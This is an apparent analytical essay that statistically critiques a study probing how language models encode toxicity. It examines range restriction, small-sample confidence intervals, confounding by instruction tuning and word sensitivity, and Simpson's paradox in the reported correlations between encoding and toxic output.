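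Waldis and colleagues also use description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. It measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, by counting the fewest bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. If a probe predicts the right label with probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

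In the version called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the $n_1$ labels of the first block without any prediction, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and retrain. The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(j)}$$

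where $B$ is the number of blocks and $q_{b-1}(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. The total is short if a probe learns the pattern from few examples. Compression is the cost of sending every label without prediction, divided by $L$.

Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. At ELMo's first layer, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random labels, while the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. At the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the real labels still had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits against 302.

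For toxicity, compression is highest in the early layers, just like information strength. This agreement makes it less likely that the early peak is an accident of one metric, but it does not show what kind of pattern the probes found. A simple pattern, such as texts with swear words scoring high, would also compress very well because a probe can learn it from few examples.

### What a word list could achieve

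Neither check rules out that the probes mostly detect rude words. To test this, one could train a linear model to predict the toxicity scores only from how often each word occurs in each prompt, using the same folds as for the probes. If this model reached a correlation of 0.80 in the Input scenario, the hidden states, which reached 0.83, would add little to the word counts, whereas a correlation of only 0.50 would mean that the probes use information that individual words do not provide.

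The method can already provide a rough version of this baseline. Before the first layer, a token has the same embedding in every text, so a linear probe on averaged embeddings is equivalent to a word list that gives each token a fixed value and averages the values. Information strength rises over the first third of the layers, so the layers apparently make something easier to read than it is from the embeddings alone. The later peak for Identity Attack suggests the same. The size of the difference also matters and should be reported for each attribute, because a word list would probably do well on Profanity and badly on Threat.

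Ordinary prompts may not separate the two explanations very well, since rude words and high scores usually occur together. A stricter test would use prompts with misleading words, such as friendly sentences with a swear word and threats without one. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran a similar test for a different property, the capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count baseline by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the aspect predicted. So hidden states can contain considerably more information than a word list does. For toxicity the advantage could be smaller, since Palit and colleagues traced most of their probe's signal to two features that respond to particular kinds of offensive words.

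Even a large advantage over word counts would concern only what a probe can decode, and not whether the model uses it.

### How the scores affect information strength

A correlation depends on how much the scores vary. If most prompts have nearly the same score, even a good probe will rank them poorly, because its errors are large compared with the differences between prompts. Statisticians call this range restriction.

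Suppose the probe's estimate is a linear function of the true score plus an error of constant size, and the correlation is $r$. Then $r^2$ is the share of the variance in the estimates that follows the scores, and $1 - r^2$ is the share due to error. If the standard deviation of the scores changes by a factor $u$, the first part changes by $u^2$ and the error stays the same. The new correlation is

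$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

For $r = 0.83$, the part of the variance that follows the scores is 0.689 and the error is 0.311. Halving the spread of the scores divides the part that follows them by four, to 0.172. That part is now 0.172 / (0.172 + 0.311) = 0.356 of the variance. Information strength is the square root of this share, so it falls from 0.83 to about 0.60, although the model and its hidden states have not changed.

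| Spread of scores, relative to the original | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 |

Differences of this size between attributes are realistic. A score between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ cannot have a standard deviation above $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Using the average prompt scores published by Waldis and colleagues, we calculate a limit of 0.39 for General Toxicity (average 0.19) and 0.20 for Threat (average 0.04). The actual standard deviations are smaller than these limits, and their ratio need not be one half. Still, Threat could well show a lower information strength than General Toxicity just because few prompts contain threats. Researchers could check this by choosing prompts so that all attributes have a similar spread, or they could at least report the standard deviations next to the correlations.

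The same problem affects comparisons between models in Output and Backward, where the scores are for each model's own text. If a model rarely writes anything toxic, its scores are all close to zero, and its information strength can be low for that reason alone. The problem doesn't arise in Input and Forward, where every model gets the same prompts with the same scores.

Errors in the scores also lower the correlation, an effect called attenuation. If a share $\rho$ of the variance in the scores reflects actual toxicity and the rest is random noise, the observed correlation is

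$$r_{obs} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho}$$

With a reliability of $\rho = 0.8$, a true correlation of 0.83 would appear as 0.74. Noise lowers the correlation more when the scores vary little. For example, if a hypothetical scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, $\rho$ is 0.94 when actual toxicity has a standard deviation of 0.20, but only 0.80 when that standard deviation is 0.10. Combined with range restriction, this drop in reliability would lower the observed correlation from about 0.81 to 0.53.

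In the Backward scenario, sampling the continuations also adds randomness. In the earlier example of a model that writes something abusive 2% of the time, the highest score among 25 continuations is 0.9 in about 40% of repetitions and 0.1 in the rest. No probe on the prompt could predict which score will occur. The lower peak for Backward is therefore weak evidence that models encode less about their future output than about their input.

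Some of Perspective's errors are predictable, such as high scores for harmless sentences with identity terms. Probes may well learn these errors, which would raise information strength without any better encoding of toxicity. If hidden states encoded exactly what human judges perceive, and Perspective's errors were pure noise, a probe could not exceed 0.65, the correlation between Perspective's scores and human judgments of GPT-2's text. The peak in the Output scenario is 0.72, although the comparison is rough because the 0.65 comes from 100 texts by an older model.

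*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* also averages hidden states over the generated tokens, but takes its labels from an open RoBERTa classifier and counts texts that score at least 0.5 as toxic. Its probes sort texts into two classes, so their accuracy is not directly comparable to a correlation of 0.72. Applying both sets of labels to the same hidden states would show how much the result depends on the scorer.

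Unsupervised probes do not use toxicity scores. The polarity-aware method of Sadiekh and colleagues builds on contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that classifies a statement and its opposite consistently, without labels showing which is which. People still have to put together matched pairs of harmful and safe sentences. The method also measures how consistently a model separates those pairs, so its results cannot directly replace information strength.

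## Correlations across toxicity attributes

Waldis and colleagues relate encoding to behaviour by comparing toxicity attributes and by comparing models. Across attributes, they test whether models write more toxic text of the kinds they encode more strongly.

Each attribute $a$ has an information strength $s_{\ell}^{[a]}$ at layer $\ell$ and an EMT, which is the same for all layers. The correlation at that layer is

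$$c_{\ell} = r\left(s_{\ell}^{[a]},\, \mathrm{EMT}^{[a]}\right)$$

taken over the attributes. Repeating this for every layer gives a series of correlations for each of the four scenarios. The highest are 0.81 for Input, 0.77 for Forward, 0.77 for Output and 0.69 for Backward. All four are positive, so attributes with high information strength also tend to have high EMT. Waldis and colleagues conclude that encoding an attribute more strongly "increases" the model's toxicity on that attribute.

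The comparison doesn't support that wording, because no one changed how strongly a model encodes an attribute. Profanity and Threat differ in how strongly models encode them, but also in how common they are, how people express them and how well Perspective detects them. Similarly, diseases with many research papers may also cause many deaths because common diseases lead to both, even though the papers don't increase the deaths.

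Waldis and colleagues give this result less prominence than the one across models, leaving it out of both their abstract and the key findings on their project page. But it is their most direct evidence that encoding and toxicity rise together.

### How many data points there are

A correlation from very few pairs can be high by luck. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval based on Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

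$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and the last step converts the ends of the interval back into correlations. For $r = 0.81$, $z$ is 1.127. With six pairs, the margin is $1.96/\sqrt{3} = 1.132$, so the interval on the transformed scale runs from −0.005 to 2.259, which converts back to correlations of 0.00 to 0.98. With 36 pairs, the margin shrinks to 0.341, and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.66 to 0.90.

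We calculate these intervals for the four published values:

| Scenario | Highest correlation | Interval with 6 pairs | Interval with 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.98 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| Forward | 0.77 | −0.11 to 0.97 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Output | 0.77 | −0.11 to 0.97 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Backward | 0.69 | −0.28 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.83 |

Neither the text of the paper, including the caption of the relevant figure, nor the project page gives the number of pairs used in the correlation. There would be six pairs if each attribute was averaged over the six pre-trained models before correlating, and 36 if each attribute in each model was treated as a separate pair. Waldis and colleagues introduce this part of their results as "aggregated across six popular pre-trained LMs", which suggests six pairs, but their general definition of the correlation uses values "across models",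 which would fit 36.

The correlation matters less than it appears to in the table, because 36 pairs from six similar models contain much less information than 36 independent ones. All six models have the same average expected maximum toxicity (EMT) on non-toxic prompts, 0.25, and their averages on toxic prompts range only from 0.58 to 0.63. If Profanity scores higher than Threat in one model, it very probably does so in the other five, so the other models add little new information.

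A standard correction for repeated observations estimates how many independent pairs the data are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x \rho_y}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $m$ is the number of models per attribute, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the shares of the variance in information strength and in EMT that lie between attributes rather than between models. If both shares were 0.9, the 36 pairs would be equivalent to $36 / (1 + 5 \times 0.81) \approx 7$ independent pairs. The interval for a correlation of 0.81 would then run from about 0.16 to 0.97, much closer to the first column of intervals than to the second.

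The attributes are not independent. General Toxicity, Profanity and Insult scores rise and fall together across prompts, so probes trained on them learn similar patterns and should reach similar strengths. A continuation full of swear words also raises all three EMT values. The three attributes are therefore likely to be close together on the plot whatever the relation between encoding and toxicity, so they count as fewer than three independent observations. If the six attributes amount to about four independent observations, Fisher's interval for a correlation of 0.81 runs from −0.68 to almost 1. The formula is only a rough approximation with so few points, but four observations can hardly establish even the sign of the correlation.

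If stronger encoding increases toxicity in general, the relationship should also hold for attributes nobody has scored yet. The correlation of 0.81 is weak evidence for that because it comes from only six attributes. These are attributes that Perspective scores, not a random sample, so the correlation could be read as a description of those six alone, with no sampling error. Read that way, it would not show that the relationship holds for other attributes.

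The same uncertainty affects the comparison between scenarios. Waldis and colleagues note that the correlation is lower for Backward than for the other three. On Fisher's scale, the difference between 0.81 and 0.69 is 0.28, about half the standard error of either value with six pairs. A proper test would have to account for both correlations using the same EMT values, and I would not interpret the difference without one.

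### Choosing the best layer

Each published correlation is the highest found across a model's layers, of which there are around 32. Because each layer's correlation is partly due to chance, the highest tends to be one that chance pushed up.

Suppose the true correlation were 0.60 at every layer, and the layers behaved like three independent samples of six attributes each. The largest of three normally distributed values is on average about 0.85 standard errors above their mean. On Fisher's scale, 0.60 becomes 0.693 and the standard error is 0.577, so the best layer would average about $0.693 + 0.85 \times 0.577 = 1.18$. This converts back to a correlation of 0.83, slightly more than the highest published value.

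The actual inflation may be smaller because neighbouring layers encode much the same information, so their correlations rise and fall together, and all layers share the same EMT values. If the correlation were about 0.8 in most layers, choosing the best layer would hardly raise it. However, Fisher's intervals do not account for this choice, which is another reason they are too favourable.

Researchers could avoid the problem by averaging $c_{\ell}$ over all layers, or by choosing the layer with the highest information strength before looking at EMT. A common alternative is to choose the layer using half of the data and report its correlation on the other half. Splitting the models into two groups of three would help little, because both groups would have the same six attributes and so would share most of their chance variation.

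### The average prompt score as a predictor

Even a firm correlation would need to be compared with a baseline that predicts toxicity without using the model's hidden states. One simple baseline is the prompts' average score on each attribute, which depends only on the dataset and on Perspective.

Waldis and colleagues publish these averages and the EMT values, so we can correlate the two ourselves. Across the six attributes, the averages have a mean of 0.098, and EMT has a mean of 0.605 on toxic prompts and 0.245 on non-toxic ones. The table gives each attribute's distance from those means.

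| Attribute | Average prompt score | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Toxicity | +0.092 | +0.065 | +0.135 |
| Profanity | +0.022 | +0.025 | −0.005 |
| Insult | +0.002 | −0.035 | +0.025 |
| Sexually Explicit | −0.018 | +0.065 | −0.045 |
| Identity Attack | −0.038 | −0.055 | −0.065 |
| Threat | −0.058 | −0.065 | −0.045 |

Multiplying the distances in pairs, adding up the products and rescaling gives

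$$r_{\text{toxic}} = \frac{0.01115}{\sqrt{0.01408 \times 0.01755}} = 0.71, \qquad r_{\text{non-toxic}} = \frac{0.01825}{\sqrt{0.01408 \times 0.02715}} = 0.93$$

The four published correlations for information strength range from 0.69 to 0.81. All are below 0.93, and only the one for Backward is below 0.71. Waldis and colleagues do not state whether the EMT in their correlation covers toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts or both. If it covers both, it should be closer to the non-toxic values, since most prompts in the dataset are non-toxic. The average prompt score would then probably predict toxicity better than the probes do.

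General Toxicity strongly influences these results, accounting for 60% of the squared distances in the prompt scores and 67% of those in EMT on non-toxic prompts. It also differs in kind from the other five attributes, because an insult or an obscenity usually counts as toxic too, so General Toxicity tends to score highest on almost any measure. Without it, the correlations fall to 0.57 and 0.74. Averaging the three overlapping attributes into one instead gives 0.61 and 0.91. Dropping General Toxicity from the probing correlation would be an equally useful check.

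Our calculation, like the one it is meant to test, uses very few data points. With six pairs, the intervals are −0.24 to 0.97 for the toxic prompts and 0.50 to 0.99 for the non-toxic ones. These are too wide to show that the prompt score is a better predictor than information strength, but the calculation does show that a correlation of about 0.8 with EMT is easy to obtain here and need not involve a model's internal representations.

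The average prompt score probably predicts EMT so well for two reasons. First, Perspective scores prompts and continuations with the same classifiers, so a classifier that tends to give high scores raises both numbers. Second, some attributes are more common than others on the web, which supplied the prompts and most of the models' training text.

Human-written text at least partly fits the second explanation. Subtracting the published gaps between models and humans from the models' EMT gives the average score of the human continuations for each attribute. These averages correlate with the models' EMT at 0.94 after non-toxic prompts, but at −0.17 after toxic ones. After non-toxic prompts, then, human writers and language models rank the attributes similarly, and this similarity can be found without measuring what the models encode. But *GLaM* attributes the relatively high toxicity of human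 continuations after mild prompts to how the dataset was sampled, so the ranking may partly reflect the sampling.

The frequency of toxic text in the training data probably does not fully explain how toxic a model's output is. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL-WIKI, which they describe as trained only on Wikipedia, and found that with prompts from the web its output was about as toxic as that of the other models. The prompt evidently matters a great deal, which makes it less surprising that the average prompt score is such a good predictor.

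### How the spread of scores links the two measures

An attribute's average prompt score could affect both its information strength and its EMT. When the average is low, the scores usually vary little, which limits the correlation a probe can reach. An attribute that is common in the prompts would then have high EMT and high information strength, even if the model encoded every attribute equally well.

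To estimate how large this effect could be, we assume that the probes make errors of the same absolute size on all six attributes, and that the standard deviation of each attribute's scores is proportional to the upper limit from the previous section, which depends only on the average prompt score. We can then use the formula for range restriction to calculate the information strengths of the other five attributes from the value of 0.83 for General Toxicity.

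| Attribute | Upper limit of the spread | Implied information strength |
|---|---|---|
| General Toxicity | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Profanity | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Insult | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Sexually Explicit | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Identity Attack | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Threat | 0.20 | 0.60 |

These invented strengths correlate with the published EMT at 0.74 on toxic prompts and 0.80 on non-toxic ones, so differences in spread alone could produce a correlation about as high as the published ones. Whether they do depends on the actual standard deviations, which may not follow the upper limits. Waldis and colleagues did find that models encode General Toxicity more strongly than Threat, which matches the order of these two attributes at the ends of the list.

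The link is more direct in the Output and Backward scenarios. The Output probes predict the scores of the continuations, and EMT is the average of each prompt's highest continuation score. If a model almost never writes threats, both EMT and information strength for Threat will tend to be low. The Backward probes predict the highest score for each prompt, which is the quantity that EMT averages.

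If this were the main reason for the correlations, we might expect them to be highest in Output and Backward. Backward has the lowest, which is slight evidence against the explanation. But with so few attributes, the order of the four scenarios could easily be due to chance, and sampling noise in the highest scores may lower the Backward correlation.

### Word sensitivity as a confounder

Word sensitivity could also raise both information strength and EMT.

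A linear probe can easily detect a swear word, but it can detect a threat made of ordinary words only if the model has already combined them. Profanity should therefore have higher information strength than threats, even in a model that uses neither kind of information.

EMT should also be higher for obscenity than for threats, because one obscene word in one continuation is enough to raise the maximum. Suppose a model writes an obscene word at 0.2% of positions, independently of what came before. In 25 continuations of 20 tokens each (500 positions), the chance of at least one obscene word is $1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 0.63$. A threat takes several suitable words in the right order, which happens by chance much less often. Perspective also tends to miss veiled threats, which may add to the difference.

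We can code the attributes with positive average word sensitivity (General Toxicity, Profanity and Sexually Explicit) as 1 and the others as 0. By our calculation, this label correlates with EMT at 0.96 on toxic prompts and 0.42 on non-toxic ones. The three attributes coded as 1 have the highest EMT values on toxic prompts, but a random choice of three attributes out of six would match the top three 5% of the time (1 in 20). This evidence is suggestive, but no stronger than the evidence for the probes.

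Waldis and colleagues find that models are more toxic on attributes that single words convey, and that models encode those attributes more strongly. If both findings are right, we would expect a positive correlation between information strength and EMT whether or not the encoding contributes to the toxicity. They present the correlation as a further finding and do not test whether it remains when word sensitivity is held constant.

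A single common cause can fully explain a correlation of 0.81 only if its correlations with the two measures multiply to 0.81. The average prompt score alone cannot explain the correlation on toxic prompts, because it correlates with EMT at only 0.71 and its correlation with information strength cannot exceed 1. It could explain the correlation on non-toxic prompts if it correlated with information strength at about 0.87. The word-sensitivity label could explain the correlation on toxic prompts if it correlated with information strength at about 0.85. Both values are plausible, and anyone with the probing results could check them quickly.

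The natural next step would be a regression that includes information strength, prompt score and word sensitivity together, but six attributes are too few. The regression would have to estimate four coefficients, including the constant, from six data points.

### Separating the explanations

A reasonable argument for the causal reading is that, to continue an insulting sentence in the same tone, a model needs information that the sentence is insulting. Without that information, the continuation could hardly follow the prompt's tone except through its topic and vocabulary. The Forward result fits this argument because it concerns information about the prompt in the hidden states of the tokens the model writes.

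Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that probing is purely observational, and say they address this by correlating probe performance with toxic behaviour and by running interventions. Only the interventions can address it, because a model's EMT is also an observation, and its correlation with probe performance may come from a common cause.

Still, researchers could test the causal reading with data of the kind the study already produced. If models use encoded toxicity to follow the tone of their prompts, information strength should correlate not only with EMT but also with TC, which measures how closely they follow it. The average prompt score is a weaker alternative explanation here, since it correlates with the published TC values at only 0.30 on toxic prompts and 0.60 on non-toxic ones. TC is itself a correlation and depends on the spread of the scores, so the test could still be confounded.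 But if information strength correlated with TC clearly more strongly than the average prompt score does, that would be better evidence than the present result.

Researchers could learn even more by correlating the performance of the previous section's word-count baseline with EMT across attributes. Word counts contain no information about a language model's hidden states, so a correlation near 0.8 would mean that the probing result mostly reflects how easy each attribute is to detect from words. If the correlation were near zero, that explanation would be much less convincing.

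Another test is to pair one model's information strengths with a different model's EMT values. If Mistral's encoding predicts Llama's toxicity across attributes as well as Llama's own encoding does, the correlation reflects properties of the attributes that both models share. I expect this result, because the pre-trained models differ so little in EMT. The encoding could still have a causal role, since the models might all use it in the same way, but comparing attributes could not reveal that role.

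Researchers could choose prompts so that all six attributes had a similar spread, but they would have to measure EMT again on those prompts. The spread in Output and Backward would still not be fully equal, and rare attributes would limit the number of usable prompts.

The number of attributes is harder to increase, but researchers could divide the existing ones, for example by splitting identity attacks by target group and threats by whether they contain violent words. With 40 categories, they could control for prompt score and word sensitivity and still have enough data to estimate the remaining correlation. They would have to avoid categories that largely repeat one another, as General Toxicity, Profanity and Insult do.

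A more direct approach is to stay within one attribute and compare prompts, of which the study has 22,000. For prompt $p$, let $t_p$ be its Perspective score, $\hat{t}_p$ the probe's estimate of that score, and $m_p$ the highest score among its continuations. One can then fit

$$m_p = \alpha + \beta\, t_p + \gamma\, \hat{t}_p + \text{error}$$

A positive $\gamma$ would mean that, among prompts with the same Perspective score, those whose hidden states give a higher toxicity estimate lead to more toxic output. Differences between attributes do not affect this comparison. But $\gamma$ could be positive just because the probe smooths out Perspective's errors and so measures the prompt's real toxicity better than Perspective does. Adding the estimate from a probe trained on another model would help to test this explanation. If only the estimate from the model's own hidden states helped to predict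 its output, the relevant information would at least be specific to that model.

Researchers can also compare models on the same six toxicity attributes. In this comparison, models that encode more about the toxicity of their input tend to write less toxic text.

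## Correlations across models and across conditions

For the comparison between models, Waldis and colleagues average each model's information strength over the six attributes, separately for every layer and scenario. They then correlate these averages with the models' average EMT:

$$c_{\ell} = r\left(\bar{s}_{\ell}^{(m)},\, \mathrm{EMT}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $m$ stands for a model, and each model contributes one pair of numbers. The comparison covers the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-v0.3. That makes twelve pairs, though the paper does not give a count. The "over 20" models in its abstract also include earlier OLMo checkpoints and a few other models that appear only in case studies.

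The two strongest correlations are for toxic prompts. In the Forward scenario, where the probe predicts the prompt's toxicity from the hidden states of the output, the correlation is −0.89. In the Backward scenario, where the probe predicts the toxicity of the worst output from the hidden states of the prompt, it is +0.71. Less toxic models therefore tend to encode more about the toxicity of their input and less about that of their output.

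With twelve pairs, Fisher's interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.65 for the Forward value and from 0.23 to 0.91 for the Backward one. Waldis and colleagues picked these values from many layers, four scenarios and two groups of prompts, so both are probably somewhat too large in magnitude. Still, chance alone is a much less likely explanation here than for the six attributes.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that models are generally less toxic when they "know more about input toxicity". But the twelve models differ in more than their probe results, because half of them are instruction-tuned.

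### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. It also makes the output much less toxic. The table gives the EMT of all twelve models, averaged over the six attributes.

| Model | Toxic prompts, pre-trained | Toxic prompts, instruction-tuned | Non-toxic prompts, pre-trained | Non-toxic prompts, instruction-tuned |
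|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-v0.3 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The two groups do not overlap. The most toxic instruction-tuned model, at 0.42, is well below the least toxic pre-trained one, at 0.58.

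In tuned models, the average toxicity correlation (TC) also falls from 0.29 to 0.11 on toxic prompts but rises from 0.41 to 0.52 on non-toxic prompts. The toxicity of a tuned model's worst continuation therefore still varies with small differences between mild prompts, but depends little on how toxic a clearly toxic prompt is.

Part of the drop in toxicity could come from stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant", which tuned models write often. To check this, Waldis and colleagues removed continuations that contained the most frequent five-word sequences. Toxicity rose slightly but stayed below that of the pre-trained models.

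Instruction tuning also raises information strength for input toxicity and lowers it for output toxicity, mostly in the upper layers and in the Forward and Backward scenarios, which have the strongest correlations. If tuning raises Forward strength and lowers both Backward strength and EMT, then across all twelve models EMT will correlate negatively with Forward strength and positively with Backward strength. The difference between tuned and untuned models could therefore produce both correlations, even if encoding and toxicity were unrelated within each group.

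### Instruction tuning as a confounder

To see how much of the toxicity this difference can account for, let $g$ be 1 for an instruction-tuned model and 0 for a pre-trained one. With two groups of equal size, the Pearson correlation between $g$ and EMT is the difference between the group averages divided by twice the standard deviation of all twelve values. By our own calculation from the table above, for toxic prompts,

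$$r(g, \mathrm{EMT}) = \frac{0.328 - 0.618}{2 \times 0.1546} = -0.94$$

For non-toxic prompts, the same calculation gives −0.998. So a variable that records only whether a model was instruction-tuned predicts toxicity at least as well as information strength does. With so few models, the difference between −0.94 and −0.89 is not meaningful, but any claim about encoding has to rest on a measure that predicts toxicity better than this variable does.

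Instruction tuning might teach a model to encode the toxicity of its prompt more strongly, and the model might use that information to avoid a toxic reply. Encoding would then be a mediator, a step on the path from tuning to lower toxicity. Alternatively, tuning might change encoding and toxicity separately, which would make it a confounder. In either case, we should see a strong negative correlation across all twelve models. The difference would appear within each group. If encoding is the mechanism, the tuned models that encode input toxicity most strongly should also be the least toxic of the tuned models. If tuning is only a confounder, encoding and toxicity should be unrelated among the tuned models.

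The correlation that remains within the groups, called a partial correlation, follows from three ordinary ones:

$$r_{sE \cdot g} = \frac{r_{sE} - r_{sg}\, r_{gE}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sg}^2)(1 - r_{gE}^2)}}$$

Here $s$ is Forward information strength and $E$ is EMT. Two of the three values are known, $r_{sE} = -0.89$ and $r_{gE} = -0.94$. The missing one is $r_{sg}$, the correlation between information strength and instruction tuning, which the paper does not report. Given the other two, it must lie between about 0.68 and 0.99. We calculate what would remain for several values in that range:

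| Correlation between information strength and instruction tuning | Correlation left within the groups |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.67 |
| 0.85 | −0.51 |
| 0.90 | −0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.98 | +0.42 |

The published correlation of −0.89 is compatible with a fairly strong negative relation within the groups, no relation, or a positive one. Anyone with the twelve information strengths could work out which in a few minutes.

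One detail in the results counts against a pure confounder. Waldis and colleagues report that tuning changes encoding most for attributes that depend little on single words, especially Threat and Insult, and that it also reduces toxicity most for context-dependent attributes such as Threat. If the gap between the groups fully explained the model-level correlation, we might expect the correlation to be strongest for those attributes. Instead, it is strongest for Sexually Explicit and Profanity. This argument is not decisive, because a correlation also depends on how much the models vary within each group, but it is a reason to run the within-group analysis.

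### How tuned models could raise Forward strength by refusing

The Forward probe uses hidden states from the model's own output, so its results can depend on what the model has written. Suppose a tuned model responds to most toxic prompts with a polite refusal and continues the other prompts normally. A probe could then learn to identify toxic prompts from the words of the refusals. Refusing would both raise Forward strength and, because the refusals are polite, lower EMT. The stronger encoding would then be a result of the model's behaviour, not its cause.

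Researchers could test this by refitting the Forward probes without refusals and stock phrases. Waldis and colleagues already have a suitable filter, but they describe using it only to measure toxicity. Another test is to predict the prompt's toxicity from word counts in the continuation. If this worked much better on the output of tuned models than on that of pre-trained ones, wording would be a simple explanation for the rise in Forward strength. The Input scenario avoids the problem because its probes read only the prompt. A strong negative correlation within the tuned models in that scenario would be more convincing than the −0.89.

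The positive Backward correlation has a different weakness, the range restriction described earlier. The scores that the Backward probe predicts vary less in tuned models. The gap in EMT between toxic and non-toxic prompts is 0.37 for the pre-trained models and 0.24 for the tuned ones, about 65% as large. If the overall spread of the scores shrinks by the same factor, we calculate that an information strength of 0.67 would fall to about 0.51 even if the model encoded toxicity equally well. Tuned models would then have both lower EMT and lower Backward strength, consistent with the correlation of +0.71.

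### Correlations within each group

The pre-trained models differ too little in toxicity to settle the question. OLMo's toxicity of 0.58 on toxic prompts accounts for 78% of the group's variance, so any correlation within the group would mostly reflect the difference between OLMo and the rest.

That comparison does fit the published conclusion. OLMo is the least toxic of the six, and Waldis and colleagues note that it encodes toxicity strongly and consistently. But they attribute both to its carefully curated training data, which would make the data a common cause. How training data affects encoding is also less clear than they suggest. In a controlled comparison, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding toxic text to the training data made probes for toxicity more accurate.

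The tuned models are more informative, with EMT values from 0.21 to 0.42. The limited evidence about their encoding does not obviously support the negative correlation between encoding strength and toxicity. Llama-2 encodes toxicity less strongly than Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, yet its tuned version, Llama-2-Chat, is the least toxic of all twelve models. OLMo encodes toxicity strongly, and its tuned version is the most toxic of the tuned models. If the tuned versions inherit these differences in encoding, both cases contradict the correlation. However, tuning may have changed which models encode toxicity more strongly, and two models are weak evidence.

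Each group also has only six models, so a correlation within one group would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value for its 95% interval to exclude zero. Combining the two groups, after subtracting each group's average, lowers the threshold to about 0.60.

One can also compare changes by subtracting the pre-trained model's values from those of its tuned version in each of the six pairs, which removes whatever the two have in common. EMT on toxic prompts falls by 0.16 for OLMo, 0.25 for Llama-3, 0.27 for OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1, 0.37 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama-2. If tuning reduces toxicity by strengthening the encoding, Forward strength should rise most in Llama-2 and least in OLMo. This comparison would show whether the two changes are correlated, but it would not establish causation, because it does not intervene on the encoding and better tuning could improve both.

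### Why twelve models are fewer than twelve observations

Fisher's interval assumes independent observations, but these models are related. Each tuned model started from the weights of a pre-trained model in the same comparison. Three of the six pairs come from Meta and two from the developers of OLMo, who probably reuse data and training methods from one version to the next. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are nearly duplicates. Their pre-trained versions differ by 0.01 in EMT on toxic prompts and have the same rounded TC values, and their tuned versions differ by 0.03 in EMT.

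Shared ancestry inflates a correlation's apparent precision only if it makes models similar in both measures. A model's toxicity is only weakly related to that of its tuned version. Across the six pairs, we calculate a correlation of −0.51 between the two versions' EMT on toxic prompts, mostly because of OLMo. Encoding is more likely to carry over, since instruction tuning changes the lower layers little. The effective number of observations is therefore hard to determine, but it is probably below twelve. With six, the interval for the correlation of −0.89 would run from −0.99 to −0.28.

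Leaving out one model family at a time would be a simple check. If the correlation stayed near −0.89 without the three Llama pairs, it would not depend on one company's methods, though it would still depend on instruction tuning, because every family contains as many tuned models as pre-trained ones.

### Why the sign reverses

Stronger encoding is associated with more toxicity across attributes, but stronger encoding of the input is associated with less toxicity across models. These correlations would contradict each other if both described the effect of encoding on toxicity, but both can be true of the same data, as an invented example with three models and three attributes shows. Each cell gives information strength followed by EMT.

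| | Threat | Insult | Profanity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.45 |
| Model C | 0.80, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.45 | 0.80, 0.50 | |

Within every model, EMT rises with information strength, and the correlation is exactly 1. The attribute averages in the bottom row also correlate at 1, while the model averages in the last column correlate at −1. Across all nine cells, the correlation is −0.71.

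In Simpson's paradox, a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Here each model is a group of three attributes, and the positive relation within each model becomes negative across the nine cells. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relation between group averages also holds inside the groups. The table doesn't show how strengthening a model's encoding would affect its toxicity, because no model's encoding changes. A reader who saw only the last column would therefore have no basis for concluding that a stronger encoding would make a model less toxic.

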